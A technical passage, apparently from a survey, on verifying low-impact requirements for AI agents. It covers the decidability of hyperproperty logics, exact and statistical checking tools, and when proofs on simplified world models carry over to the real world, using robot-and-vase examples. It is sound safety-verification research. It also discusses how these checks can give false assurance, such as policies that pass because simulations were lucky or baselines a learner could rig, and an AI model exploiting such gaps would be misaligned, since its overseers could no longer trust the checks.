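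∃σ. ( ∃π:σ. ∀π′:σ. G ⋀ₐ (a_π ↔ a_π′) ) ∧ P(G F marked_σ) > 0

Here a stands for any letter. The first part means all paths of the policy σ contain the same letters, so the policy's choices don't depend on chance events. The second part means the machine has a positive probability of visiting marked states infinitely often. The formula is true exactly when the machine accepts some sequence. An algorithm that could check every PHL formula would therefore solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

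The first part of the formula is a hyperproperty, and it takes information away from the policy. In our running example, if the robot could see the gust coming, it would move the vase only when the gust came from the left, and the vase would never break. This policy acts differently in different runs, so the first part excludes it. Under the best blind policy, the vase still breaks half of the time.

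A blind policy may also need unlimited memory. Suppose a robot glues one vase after another to a stand, and at each step the glue sets with probability 1/2. If the robot lets go before the glue has set, the vase falls and breaks. A robot that can see the glue just waits until it has set. A blind robot that waits k steps breaks the vase with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if it always waits equally long, it will almost surely break a vase at some point. But if it waits one step longer each time, the probability that it never breaks one is

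(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.29.

A policy with finite memory cannot count these ever longer waits, so an algorithm that tried policies with one memory state, then two, then three would never find one that works, even though policies with infinite memory can work. We can solve this example by hand, but no general method works for every machine.

Ábrahám and colleagues use the same emptiness problem to prove that HyperPCTL is undecidable for policies that may use memory and randomness. HyperPCTL has no quantifiers over paths, so they compare copies of the MDP that follow the same policy and require the letters to agree with probability 1.

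In a second proof, Dimitrova and colleagues use two policies. The first writes down the sequence in a part of the MDP that contains no chance, and the second operates the machine and must use the same letters. The first policy cannot see the machine, so the sequence doesn't depend on what the machine does. It follows that PHL is undecidable even for formulas of the form

∀σ₁ … ∀σₙ. ( (∀π₁:σ₁ … ∀πₙ:σₙ. ψ) → a bound on probabilities ).

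Many low-impact formulas have this form, including the one for an inaction baseline.

### What restricting the policies gains and loses

Both logics become decidable if we consider only memoryless deterministic policies, because an algorithm can go through all of them. With 100 states and 3 actions in each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so trying them all is rarely practical.

Ábrahám and colleagues show that for HyperPCTL, this restricted problem is NP-complete in the number of states when the formula is that some policy has a given property. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Here the proposed solution is a policy, and checking it means checking a Markov chain. If the formula is instead that every policy has the property, the problem is coNP-complete, because a single policy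 without the property proves the formula false.

The hardness proof encodes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". In the MDP, the policy moves along a chain of states and chooses "true" or "false" for each variable in turn. Each clause has its own chain, labeled with the values that would satisfy it. The formula requires the policy's path to match each clause's path in at least one position. Every transition has probability 1, so the problem is hard even when the MDP is deterministic.

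Dimitrova and colleagues show that PHL is also decidable for deterministic policies with any fixed number b of memory states. The number of candidate policies grows quickly with b. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 candidates for b = 1, about 10¹² for b = 2, and about 2 × 10²³ for b = 3.

The restriction can change the answer. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with a state s₀ that has two actions, one that leads to another state s₁ and one that stays in s₀. They ask whether some policy reaches s₁ with probability exactly 0.5. We can picture this as a robot next to a vase. The robot can push the vase or wait, and s₁ means the vase is broken.

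| | No randomness in the policy | Randomness in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Memory | 0 or 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

A robot needs both randomness and memory to break the vase with probability 0.5. It can toss a coin at the first step to decide whether to push the vase and, if it doesn't push then, remember never to push it later. A robot without memory that pushes with probability 0.01 at every step will eventually break the vase with probability 1, and a robot without randomness either pushes at some point or never does.

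A proof about all memoryless deterministic policies therefore doesn't necessarily cover an agent that keeps notes. The restriction can also exclude every policy that meets the requirements. In our running example, suppose the robot must dust with probability at least 0.9 and may raise the probability of breakage by at most 0.046. Always dusting raises it by 0.05, which is too much, and the other two actions don't clean the shelf. A randomized policy that dusts with probability 0.9 raises the probability of breakage by 0.045 and meets both conditions.

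For some questions, restricting policies to memoryless deterministic ones even makes the problem harder. Gerlach and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, several questions about whether a policy can make probabilities equal are strongly NP-hard, meaning they are hard even when the numbers in the model are small. General policies can reach every value between two extremes by mixing them, but memoryless deterministic policies reach only separate values, so one has to search for a combination of choices that gives the right value.

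A deadline also makes checking decidable, even when policies can use both memory and randomness. If only the first T steps count, a policy is a finite table that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The probability of any event within T steps is then a polynomial in these probabilities. A PHL formula about these T steps becomes a statement about polynomials with real variables, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all such statements. But the table may be enormous. With two actions and two random outcomes at each step, there are about 10¹² histories after 20 steps. A similar approach works for discounted deviations, because late steps hardly count, but the result may be inconclusive if the deviation is very close to ε.

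### Which low-impact requirements are decidable?

An undecidable logic can contain many decidable formulas. The proofs show that no algorithm can check every formula in PHL or HyperPCTL, but they don't show that any particular low-impact requirement is hard to check.

Consider the requirement that, under every policy, the vase break with a probability within ε of the baseline's. Its PHL formula has the undecidable form above, but its condition on paths applies only to the baseline policy, which it forces to do nothing. The baseline therefore contributes only its breakage probability q, and every policy must satisfy

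P(F broken) ≤ q + ε and P(F broken) ≥ q − ε.

We can check the two bounds separately, because all policies satisfy both if and only if all satisfy the first and all satisfy the second. Ábrahám and colleagues point out that a formula with one "for all policies" and a single probability bound is still decidable. We only need to calculate the highest and lowest probabilities, which takes polynomial time. A bound on the ratio of the two probabilities works the same way. By contrast, we can't split the statement "below 0.5 or above 0.5", because some policies may satisfy only the first part and others only the second.

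Finding a useful low-impact policy is slightly harder, since a single policy must meet several conditions at once. There may be one policy that cleans the shelf and another that protects the vase, but none that does both. Gerlach and colleagues showed in 2026 that it is decidable whether a policy with memory and randomness can meet such a combination of bounds on reaching certain states. The computation required is exponential only in the number of different events, such as "the shelf is clean" and "the vase is broken", so with two events it is polynomial in the size of the model.

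Shared-randomness pairing is equally easy if the robot can observe the outside events and those events determine the baseline run. We treat each pair of agent and baseline states as a single state in a larger MDP. The robot can work out the baseline state from the events it observes, so it has all the information that a policy for this MDP needs.

Checking that warehouse robot 2 makes little difference to robot 1's success is undecidable. Robot 1 has to make the same moves on all paths, so it can't react to what happens. This lets us encode a known undecidable problem, which is to decide whether some finite input sequence gives a probabilistic automaton a probability above ε of ending in a marked state.

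Robot 1's moves are the letters, and its goal is behind a door that only robot 2 can open. If robot 2 does nothing, robot 1 never reaches the goal. If robot 2 opens the door, robot 1 reaches the goal exactly when the machine ends in a marked state. Opening the door therefore violates the requirement if and only if some sequence of letters makes the machine end in a marked state with probability above ε. Finding a plan for robot 2 is no easier, because if its task is to open the door, it has only one plan, and checking that plan means solving the same undecidable problem.

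The requirement becomes decidable if the world model includes a fixed rule for how robot 1 behaves and reacts. The baseline is then a single policy again, and the highest and lowest probabilities are enough to check the requirement.

| Low-impact requirement | Proving it for all policies | Finding a policy that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, every baseline run with the same outside events | polynomial time | polynomial time if the robot can work out the baseline run |
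| No probabilities, some similar baseline run | PSPACE | decidable |
| Comparison of probabilities with one fixed baseline | polynomial time | polynomial time for a fixed number of events |
| Shared randomness, baseline run known from observable events | polynomial time | polynomial time for a fixed number of events |
| Deviation at any step from a baseline run with chance events that the robot cannot observe | unclassified | unclassified |
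| Effect on another robot's blind plans | undecidable | undecidable |

Ability-based measures belong in the same rows as the plain distance, because one can calculate the abilities beforehand. The highest probability of reaching a state and the highest expected reward both take polynomial time to calculate.

None of the results above settles the row marked "unclassified". If we combine the agent's world and the baseline world into one MDP, a policy could react to chance events in the baseline world, which no real agent can observe. If we hide these events from the policy, it has to act with incomplete information, as in the undecidability proofs. But those proofs don't apply directly, because in them the agent's letters control the hidden machine, whereas here the agent cannot influence the hidden events.

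The lane-change formula, which compares two policies that differ only in entering the opposite lane, is also only partly classified. If different states can have the same labels, the policies must act on incomplete information, and one could probably adapt the two-robot encoding. If every state has its own label, the policies can react to everything, and neither the undecidability proofs nor the simple calculation of extremes applies. A requirement that also includes the reverse matching, where every baseline run must be close to some agent run, is easy to classify for a given policy but not when we search for a policy with unlimited memory. All of these open cases are decidable if there is a deadline.

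## Which checks are feasible in practice?

Researchers have built and timed tools for some of the decidable requirements and devised partial methods for some undecidable ones. The largest model these tools can handle ranges from a few dozen states to millions, depending on the requirement. For models too large for these tools, sampling is usually the only option.

### Comparing probabilities exactly

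Gerlach and colleagues developed an exact method for relational properties, their term for comparisons of weighted sums of probabilities. Each probability may concern a different event, starting state or policy. The event can be that a run reaches a set of states, never leaves it, returns to it infinitely often, or eventually stays in it for good.

One of their examples is already a low-impact requirement. In the notation used earlier, it is

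∀σ. ∀σ₀. |P(F broken_σ) − P(F broken_σ₀)| ≤ ε.

Under this requirement, the probability that the vase breaks differs by at most ε between any two policies the robot might follow. The robot can therefore hardly affect the vase, whatever it learned in training. Like the earlier PHL formula, the requirement holds for ε = 0.05 in our running example but would fail if the robot could also smash the vase. It best suits things that should be completely out of the robot's reach.

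Doing nothing is one of the policies, so the requirement also limits how far the robot can deviate from inaction. To compare the robot only with inaction, we can add a copy of the world in which the robot can only wait, and start the baseline there. This works because relational properties allow different starting states. We can't write "σ₀ always does nothing" instead, because relational properties have no conditions on paths.

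The algorithm has four steps:

1. List every combination of starting state and policy in the property. A policy with memory can remember where it started, so the algorithm can treat each combination separately.
2. For each combination, "unfold" the model by adding to every state a record of which of the events have already happened.
3. Give a reward the first time each event happens, equal to the event's weight in the property. The expected total reward is then the weighted sum of the probabilities.
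4. Calculate the highest and lowest expected total that any policy can achieve, and add up the results for all combinations.

In the vase example, breaking the vase has weight 1 under σ and −1 under σ₀. The expected total is between 0.5 and 0.55 under σ, and between −0.55 and −0.5 under σ₀. Their sum is between −0.05 and 0.05, so the requirement holds for ε = 0.05.

The third step uses an ordinary reward in place of a comparison of probabilities, but only to find the two extreme policies. The comparison with ε comes afterwards. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that rewards cannot express such comparisons, because the reward here doesn't have to rank the policies by how good they are.

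### How small influences add up

Gerlach and colleagues illustrate the method with John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. The trick is to toss the coin twice, recording each result as 0 or 1, and to repeat this until the two results differ. The first result of that pair is the outcome. If the bias is constant, 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the outcome is fair.

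Suppose instead that the bias can change from toss to toss, with the probability of 0 always between 0.59 and 0.61. We can model this as an MDP in which an adversary chooses the bias before each toss, and ask whether the outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely under every policy of the adversary. The algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to the outcome 0 and −1 to the outcome 1, then calculates the highest and lowest expected reward. The results show that the two probabilities are not always equal but never differ by more than 0.1.

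We can check this by hand. The adversary favours 0 most by setting the probability of 0 to 0.61 on the first toss and 0.59 on the second. A round then gives 01 with probability 0.61 × 0.41 ≈ 0.250 and 10 with probability 0.39 × 0.59 ≈ 0.230. Any other result leads to a new round, so the final outcome is 0 with probability 0.250/0.480 ≈ 0.521 and 1 with probability 0.479. The difference is about 0.042.

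A longer version tosses the coin 20 times and accepts the first result if there are as many zeros as ones. The adversary has the same influence on each toss as before, but because there are more tosses, it can now make the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. (The paper's commentary says that the difference stays within 0.1, but its table of results and a direct calculation both contradict this.) Similarly, an agent could have very little influence at each step and still have a considerable effect on the final result. A low-impact requirement should therefore limit the total effect, as the relational property does.

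### Which comparisons are cheap?

Unfolding is the part of the algorithm that takes the most computation. With m different events, there are 2ᵐ possible records of which have happened so far, so the unfolded model can have 2ᵐ times as many states as the original. That is at most four times as many for two events, but up to about a million times as many for 20. Some such growth is probably unavoidable, because Gerlach and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. For instance, a robot that has to visit 20 rooms may need to remember which ones it has visited.

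They also identify three cases that take only polynomial time. In the first, the number of different events is fixed. In the second, every probability in the property has its own policy. The low-impact requirement above belongs here, because one probability uses σ and the other uses σ₀. In the third, all the target states are absorbing, so a run that reaches one stays there, as with the outcomes of the coin toss. Each run can then reach only one target, so the policy needs no memory of earlier targets.

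A broken vase is not usually an absorbing state in this sense, because the rest of the world keeps changing. But the vase stays broken, so the current state shows whether it has ever been broken, and no separate record is needed. The same is true of any permanent damage. A record is needed for temporary events, such as a door having been open at some point.

If there are 1,000 things to protect, we can use 1,000 separate checks to prove that the robot hardly affects any of them. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure takes much more computation, because it needs a comparison for every combination of values.

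Searching for a single policy that meets several requirements at once still takes polynomial time in the same three cases if the requirements are only that certain probabilities be close. If the policy must also make some probabilities differ by more than ε, the problem can become NP-complete. Each such difference can be positive or negative, so there may be exponentially many combinations of signs to try.

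### A janitor who might be in the way

Gerlach and colleagues include a test case that is effectively a low-impact requirement, though they don't call it one. A robot and a janitor take turns moving on a square grid. The robot follows a fixed route along the bottom edge to the lower right corner, then up to its goal in the upper right corner. The janitor can block the robot by standing in its way. The requirement is that the robot's probability of reaching its goal differ by at most 0.00001 between any two janitor policies.

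The requirement holds if the janitor starts in the upper right corner, but fails if the janitor starts next to that corner, because the janitor can then always stop the robot. This requirement is similar to the undecidable one for the two warehouse robots, but it is easy to check because the robot's behaviour is part of the world model.

On a laptop, the tool took about 7 seconds for a 100 × 100 grid (about a million states) and less than a minute for a 200 × 200 grid (eight million). It ran out of memory on a 300 × 300 grid (27 million). Eight million states can represent only about 23 yes-or-no features, so a detailed model of even one room would be too large for this method unless someone first simplified it.

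Running time depends on how quickly the calculation converges as well as on the number of states. The coin model with 400 tosses per round has only 160,000 states but took half an hour, because a round can restart many times, which slows convergence. The tool approximates expected rewards to within about one part in a million and takes this error into account before returning a result. If the true difference is almost exactly ε, as with ε = 0.05 in our running example, the result may be inconclusive.

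### Searching for a policy with a solver

Ábrahám and colleagues use a more general method to check HyperPCTL formulas on MDPs, but it only covers memoryless deterministic policies. They translate the model and the formula into one long list of logical and arithmetic conditions. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for values of the variables that meet all of them.

For each state, one variable represents the action the policy takes there. If the formula compares two runs, other variables encode, for each pair of states, whether each part of the formula is true and how likely each event is. Equations relate these probabilities to those at the next step. To check a formula about all policies, the solver searches for a policy that violates it. If none exists, the formula is true.

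The equations alone would allow wrong answers. Suppose that in some state the robot waits forever and the vase is safe. The equation for the probability p that the vase breaks is then p = p, which is true for any number. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore add a condition that p can be above zero only if a path leads from that state to one where the vase is broken.

They designed the method with security in mind. In one application, a program encrypts data with a secret key while an attacker's program counts upwards until the encryption finishes. The probability of each final count should be the same for every key; otherwise the attacker can learn something about the key from how long the encryption takes.

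Gerlach and colleagues compared their tool with HyperProb, which uses an SMT encoding, and HyperPAYNT, which can rule out whole groups of policies at once. Both tools consider only memoryless deterministic policies. The table shows some of the results under a one-hour time limit.

| Model | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption timing, small | 423 | under 1 s | 3,055 s | under 1 s |
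| Encryption timing, large | 307,175 | 25 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| Coin, 20 tosses per round, equal probabilities | 383 | under 1 s | over 1 hour | under 1 s |
| Coin, 200 tosses per round, equal probabilities | 39,803 | 11 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Thread scheduling | 60,012 | under 1 s | out of memory | 1,076 s |
| Janitor, 100 × 100 grid | 994,803 | 7 s | not supported | over 1 hour |

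On the first model, the new tool was more than 3,000 times as fast as HyperProb, and on the thread-scheduling model it was more than 1,000 times as fast as HyperPAYNT. For the encryption models, it spent almost all of its time building the model rather than checking it. HyperProb doesn't support the janitor requirement because it allows only one policy in a formula. With a single policy, the requirement would compare the janitor with himself and always hold.

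The speed-up is partly due to solving a different problem, because several of these requirements become harder to check when only memoryless deterministic policies are allowed. In addition, the other two tools are built for a more expressive logic and don't take advantage of the easy cases.

Checking only simple policies can also give false assurance. One benchmark tests whether an event is at least as likely from one starting state as from another under every policy. In four of the seven models, which have between 10 and 48 states, this property held for memoryless deterministic policies but not for general ones. A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on where the run started.

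### Partial answers to undecidable questions

Under the warehouse requirement, robot 2 should make little difference to whether robot 1 succeeds, as long as robot 1 makes the same moves in both plans. No algorithm can check every requirement of this kind. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore provide two procedures for PHL, one that can prove such a formula and one that can refute it.

The proof procedure assumes a single controller that acts in both copies of the world and observes everything in them. This controller can do anything two separate policies can, and often more. If even this controller can't make the two probabilities differ by more than ε, no pair of separate policies can, so the requirement holds. If the controller can, the result is inconclusive.

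The procedure builds the product of the two copies and removes every action that would violate the condition on paths, which here requires robot 1 to make the same moves in both copies. This works only if any violation of the condition can be detected from a finite part of the two runs. The procedure then uses linear programming to find the largest difference the controller can achieve. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

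The procedure can fail to prove a true requirement. Suppose robot 1's goal is behind the left or the right door, with probability 1/2 each, and robot 2 can unlock both doors or leave them locked. Robot 1 has to make the same moves whatever happens by chance, so it has to pick a door blindly. It succeeds half of the time if robot 2 unlocks the doors and never if robot 2 doesn't, so the difference in its chance of success is 1/2. But the imagined controller sees where the goal is in the copy with unlocked doors and sends robot 1 to that door in both copies. The moves are still the same in both copies, but the difference is now 1. With ε = 0.6, the requirement is true, but the procedure can't prove it.

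This problem does not arise if the baseline is inaction and only the probabilities are compared, because nothing then connects the robot's actions in one copy to events in the other. The controller could still react in one copy to a gust in the other, but the gust would only act as an extra coin toss, which a policy could make for itself. The procedure's upper limit is therefore exact, and it agrees with the separate calculations of Gerlach and colleagues.

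The refutation procedure searches for a counterexample among deterministic policies with limited memory. One program proposes policies that meet the condition on paths, and another calculates the probabilities. If the probabilities differ by no more than ε, the procedure excludes these policies and tries new ones. It ends when it finds a violation or has tried every candidate within the memory limit. If it finds no violation, there may still be one among policies that use more memory or randomness.

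Dimitrova and colleagues implemented only the refutation procedure. They tested it on robots that start in different parts of a grid and head for the same cell, with ε = 0.25. It found a violation in every case:

| Grid | States | Candidates tried | Time to propose policies | Time to calculate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 3, two robots | 16 | 6 | 12 s | 3 s |
| Size 7, two robots | 256 | 5 | 19 s | 3 s |
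| Size 9, two robots | 625 | 7 | 168 s | 5 s |
| Size 4, three robots | 36 | 9 | 556 s | 5 s |

Proposing policies takes nearly all the time and gets harder as the search goes on. With three robots, each of the first five candidates took about 4 seconds and the ninth took 460. Calculating the probabilities never took much more than half a second per candidate. These models are thousands of times smaller than those in which Gerlach and colleagues could check the janitor. It is therefore worth trying to rewrite a requirement as a comparison of probabilities without conditions on paths, for instance by giving the other robots fixed rules.

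### Sampling

A learned world model, such as a neural network that predicts what happens next, usually doesn't come with a list of states. But if we can run it as a simulator, we can estimate how often the vase breaks with the agent and how often it breaks under the baseline. This is called statistical model checking. The number of runs needed depends on the precision we want and how much the outcomes vary, but not on the number of states, although each run may take longer in a model with more states.

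Wang's HyperPSTL and Ahmadian and Torfah's QHL are logics for comparing runs, and both come with statistical methods. Gerlach and colleagues mention that the tool UPPAAL-SMC can compare the probabilities of reaching two targets within a cost limit in a Markov chain.

The way we pair the simulated runs affects how many we need. Let A be 1 if the vase breaks in the agent's run and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the baseline run. We want to estimate the average of A − B, which is the difference between the two probabilities. This average doesn't depend on how the runs are paired, but the variance does:

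Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For dusting, the vase breaks with probability 0.55, and for doing nothing with probability 0.5. If each run has its own gust, the covariance is 0 and the variance is

0.55 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4975.

If both runs have the same gust, they differ only when the robot drops a vase that would have survived. A − B is then 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is

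0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

Using the same gusts in both runs of a pair makes the variance about ten times smaller, so we need about a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. To estimate the difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, we need about 1,800 pairs with shared gusts, compared with about 19,100 with separate gusts.

Sharing randomness doesn't always help:

| Robot's action | Difference in probability | Variance with separate gusts | Variance with shared gusts |
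|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 0.05 | 0.4975 | 0.0475 |
| Smash the vase | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move the vase | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving the vase reverses the outcome every time, so A − B is always 1 or −1, and sharing the gust doubles its variance compared with separate runs. But only runs that share the gust show the reversal. One set of paired simulations therefore provides estimates for two of the three readings discussed earlier, the comparison of probabilities and shared-randomness pairing.

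Starting both simulations with the same random seed may not keep their random events matched. If the robot's action uses up one random number, every later event in its run gets a different number from the one in the baseline run. The estimated difference between the probabilities is still correct on average, but most of the saving may be lost, and the estimate for shared-randomness pairing may be wrong. It is safer to give each source of chance, such as the wind, its own stream of random numbers.

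### What a confidence bound guarantees

Suppose a statistical check gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.06 for how much dusting raises the probability of breakage. If we repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The robot would pass with a tolerance of 0.07 and fail with a tolerance of 0.03. If the tolerance and the true difference were both exactly 0.05, no number of samples would be likely to settle the question, because the interval would keep shrinking around the tolerance. For the same reason, sampling can show that a difference is small but not that it is exactly zero.

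The sample sizes above use the normal approximation, which is good for large samples but not an exact guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any sample size. With shared gusts, however, it requires about 74,000 pairs instead of 1,800, because it uses only the fact that A − B is between −1 and 1, not the small variance. Bounds that use the observed variance are a compromise between the two.

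Rare disasters are harder to rule out by sampling. If no disaster happens in N independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about 3/N per run. To show that the probability is below one in a million, we would need about three million runs without a disaster. For the same reason, sampling can't establish a limit on the worst possible run. If the deviation stays below ε in 10,000 runs, it may still exceed ε in up to about one run in 3,300.

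Each simulation also has to stop at some point. A check that covers 1,000 steps gives no information about a vase that breaks at step 1,001, unless we have another reason to think late damage is unlikely.

The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the runs. It can't show that every policy meets a requirement, because there are infinitely many policies and the worst one may be hard to find. We can train a second agent to cause as large a deviation as possible. If the deviation exceeds ε, we have a counterexample, but if it doesn't, a better agent might still find one.

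Testing many policies and keeping one that passes weakens the guarantee. If we test 100 policies that all slightly exceed the tolerance, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a policy, about five will pass. Keeping the chance of any false pass below 5% requires reducing the chance for each test to 0.05%, which takes three to four times as many runs. A training process may compare millions of policies, and will tend to favour those that were lucky in the simulations. The final policy should therefore be tested on runs that played no part in its training.

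### Learning a policy for a hyperproperty

The methods so far check policies or search for them in a known model. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train policies that satisfy a HyperLTL formula in a world whose transition probabilities are unknown.

For formulas of the form "for every run there is another run", the HypRL method first replaces the second run with a function of the first, so the policy that produces the second run can depend on what happens in the first. Next, it turns the formula into a number that measures how clearly a group of runs satisfies or violates it. If a room must stay within 2 degrees of its baseline temperature, the number at each step is 2 minus the difference in temperature. For "always", HypRL takes the lowest number over all steps, and for "eventually" the highest. For "and", it takes the lower of two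 numbers, and for "or" the higher. It then uses the result, called the robustness value, as the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm.

In the paper's main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a small grid. The firefighter has to put out all the fires, and the medic has to reach all the victims. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic must not enter a burning cell. The formula requires that for every path the firefighter can take, the medic has a suitable path.

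Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the learning algorithm PPO using hand-designed rewards. After 5,000 training episodes on a 3 × 3 grid, the medic needed an average of 144 steps to rescue everyone with HypRL and 787 without it. On a 5 × 5 grid, it needed about 8,060 steps with HypRL, while PPO alone reached the time limit. The average distance between the two agents on the 5 × 5 grid was 2.1 cells with HypRL and 4.2 without, but an average doesn't show that they always stayed in range.

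In a second task, based on the standard Deep Sea Treasure benchmark, one agent collects treasure while another must keep a safe way out within a time limit. HypRL raised the average total from 3.2 to 24.0 in one comparison with PPO, and from 1.5 to 4.4 in one with DQN, another algorithm. A third task is a puzzle in which the agents must extend a partly matching row of dominoes into a complete match.

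The most informative results for safety come from a task in which two agents must reach their goals on a map without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared three methods after 1,000 training episodes: a learning algorithm called CQ-learning by itself, CQ-learning with a "shield" (a separate component that blocks unsafe actions), and CQ-learning with HypRL.

| Map | CQ-learning: steps / collisions | With shield: steps / collisions | With HypRL: steps / collisions |
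|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0 | 7.6 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0 | 11.9 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 / 0.01 | 11.5 / 0 | 12.5 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 / 0.20 | 33.5 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |

HypRL's agents were the fastest on three of the four maps. But on two of those three, they had more collisions on average than agents trained without HypRL, even though the formula forbids all collisions. The shield prevented all collisions, but agents using it took many more steps on some maps. Someone must design the shield beforehand, while HypRL needs only the formula.

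### Why learning gives no certificate

Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal neural network would give policies with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. But training doesn't guarantee an optimal network, as the collisions show. Even the highest possible probability may be too low, since in some worlds no policy meets the requirement.

A policy can also have a high average robustness value and still violate the requirement often. Suppose one policy keeps the room at its baseline temperature half of the time, for a robustness value of 2, and lets it differ by 3 degrees the other half, for a value of −1. Its average is 0.5. Another policy always lets the temperature differ by 1.9 degrees, which gives a value of 0.1. Training for the highest average would favour the first policy, even though it violates the requirement half of the time and the second never does.

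"For every run" also covers less in HypRL than in model checking. HypRL trains the policies behind both quantifiers, so the formula covers only the runs that those trained policies produce. If the requirement is "for every agent run there is a similar baseline run" and HypRL can choose the baseline policy freely, it might learn one that smashes the vase whenever the agent does. For a low-impact requirement, one would have to fix the baseline policy to inaction and train only the agent's policy.

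A learned policy can still be certified after training. If the network chooses its actions from the current state alone, combining it with a known MDP gives a Markov chain with no more states than the MDP. The 3 × 3 wildfire grid has 81 pairs of positions for the two agents and 32 combinations of fires and victims, so it needs at most 2,592 states. The exact methods can easily handle a chain of that size, but unlike HypRL, they need the transition probabilities.

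## Does a proof on a simplified world model hold for the world?

A verifier checks only a model of the world, and no model can include every detail of even a single room. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to err on the safe side. Where feasible, it should overapproximate the effects of the AI system and its environment, meaning it should allow everything that can really happen and possibly more.

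One way to build such a model is to group states together. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) explain in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* that the simplified model has a move from one group to another whenever some state in the first can move to some state in the second. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, but the model may also contain runs that could never happen. Suppose a vase can fall only from the edge of a shelf. If we group all places on the shelf together, the vase in the model can fall from anywhere on it.

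If a simplified model includes every run that can occur in the world, a trace property proved on the model also holds for the world. A failed check is less conclusive, because the violating run may exist only in the model.

### Removing runs

Every run of the world is also a run of the model, so a proof about the model carries over to the world if removing runs can never turn a satisfied requirement into a violated one. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed, and they prove that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. If the world violated a safety hyperproperty, some finite record of its runs would be enough to show the violation. The model contains those runs too, so the same record would show that the model violates the hyperproperty.

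One low-impact requirement is that the agent's world stay within ε of the baseline world as long as outside events are the same in both. This is a 2-safety property, so a proof of it on the model also holds for the world, even if the model adds runs on both sides of the comparison.

However, extra runs cause more false alarms for low-impact requirements than for trace properties. Suppose the modeller doesn't know whether passing lorries will shake the vase off its shelf, so the model allows it either to fall or to stay. Unless the model records the lorries as outside events, even a robot that does nothing violates the requirement. Recording them removes the false alarm, but the proof then assumes that the same lorries would pass with and without the robot.

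### A match that exists only in the model

A requirement that every agent run have a matching baseline run may fail in the world even if it has been proved for a model that includes every real run. Suppose that for every agent run, some baseline run must leave the vase in the same condition. The vase stands on the left shelf, the robot smashes it, and the model allows a gust from either side. The robot meets the requirement in the model, because a gust from the left would break an untouched vase. But in the real room, a wall blocks all wind from the left, so an untouched vase always survives and no baseline run matches the robot's.

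Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example from security. A system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which. An observer can't be certain what the secret is, because both outputs are possible whatever its value. If we remove runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, the observer learns the secret.

One remedy is to overapproximate the agent's runs and underapproximate the baseline's, so that the model includes a baseline run only if the world certainly allows it. Some models do this by distinguishing may-moves, which might be possible, from must-moves, which definitely are. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses may-moves to prove that a property holds on all paths and must-moves to prove that a path exists. In the vase example, a gust from the left would be only a may-move, so it could not provide the match.

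*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* applies the same principle to pairs of runs. The matching run may move to a group of states only if it can do so from every real state in the current group, whatever the other run does next. A tool based on this method verified 15 very small examples in under two minutes each, but the researchers had to supply the conditions for grouping states.

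Another remedy is to treat the model as a list of candidate worlds instead of one world with extra runs. For the vase, the candidates might be "always from the left", "always from the right" and "from either side". We check the requirement in each candidate separately, and the robot that smashes the vase fails in the second. If the real world is on the list, this method works for every hyperproperty, but the list may be very long.

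Research on parallel programs has produced a similar idea. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows that linearizability, the standard correctness condition for data that several programs share, does not preserve hyperproperties, but a stricter condition called strong observational refinement does. One can try to prove strong observational refinement by matching the two systems step by step. However, *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a proof can miss violations of hyperliveness when runs are infinite, and adds a condition that guarantees progress.

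### Overstating what remains reachable

A model that allows too much also makes too many states reachable. Piribauer and Zschuppe give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse model, it can be 0 after three steps, but a finer model rules this out.

For relative reachability, the effect of a modeling error depends on which side of the comparison it affects. If the model overstates what the agent can still reach, the deviation comes out too small. In the earlier cupboard example, if the model includes a key that doesn't exist, locking the vase away gets a deviation of 0 instead of 3/4.

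If the model includes states that the baseline could not really reach, the computed deviation is too large. Suppose the robot locks the vase away but the wind breaks it in the baseline run. The true deviation is then 1/4. If the model wrongly lets someone restore a broken vase, all four states are reachable in the baseline and the computed deviation rises to 3/4.

To be safe, we can overestimate reachability for the baseline and underestimate it for the agent:

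(1/|S|) Σₛ max(R⁺(s′ₜ; s) − R⁻(sₜ; s), 0),

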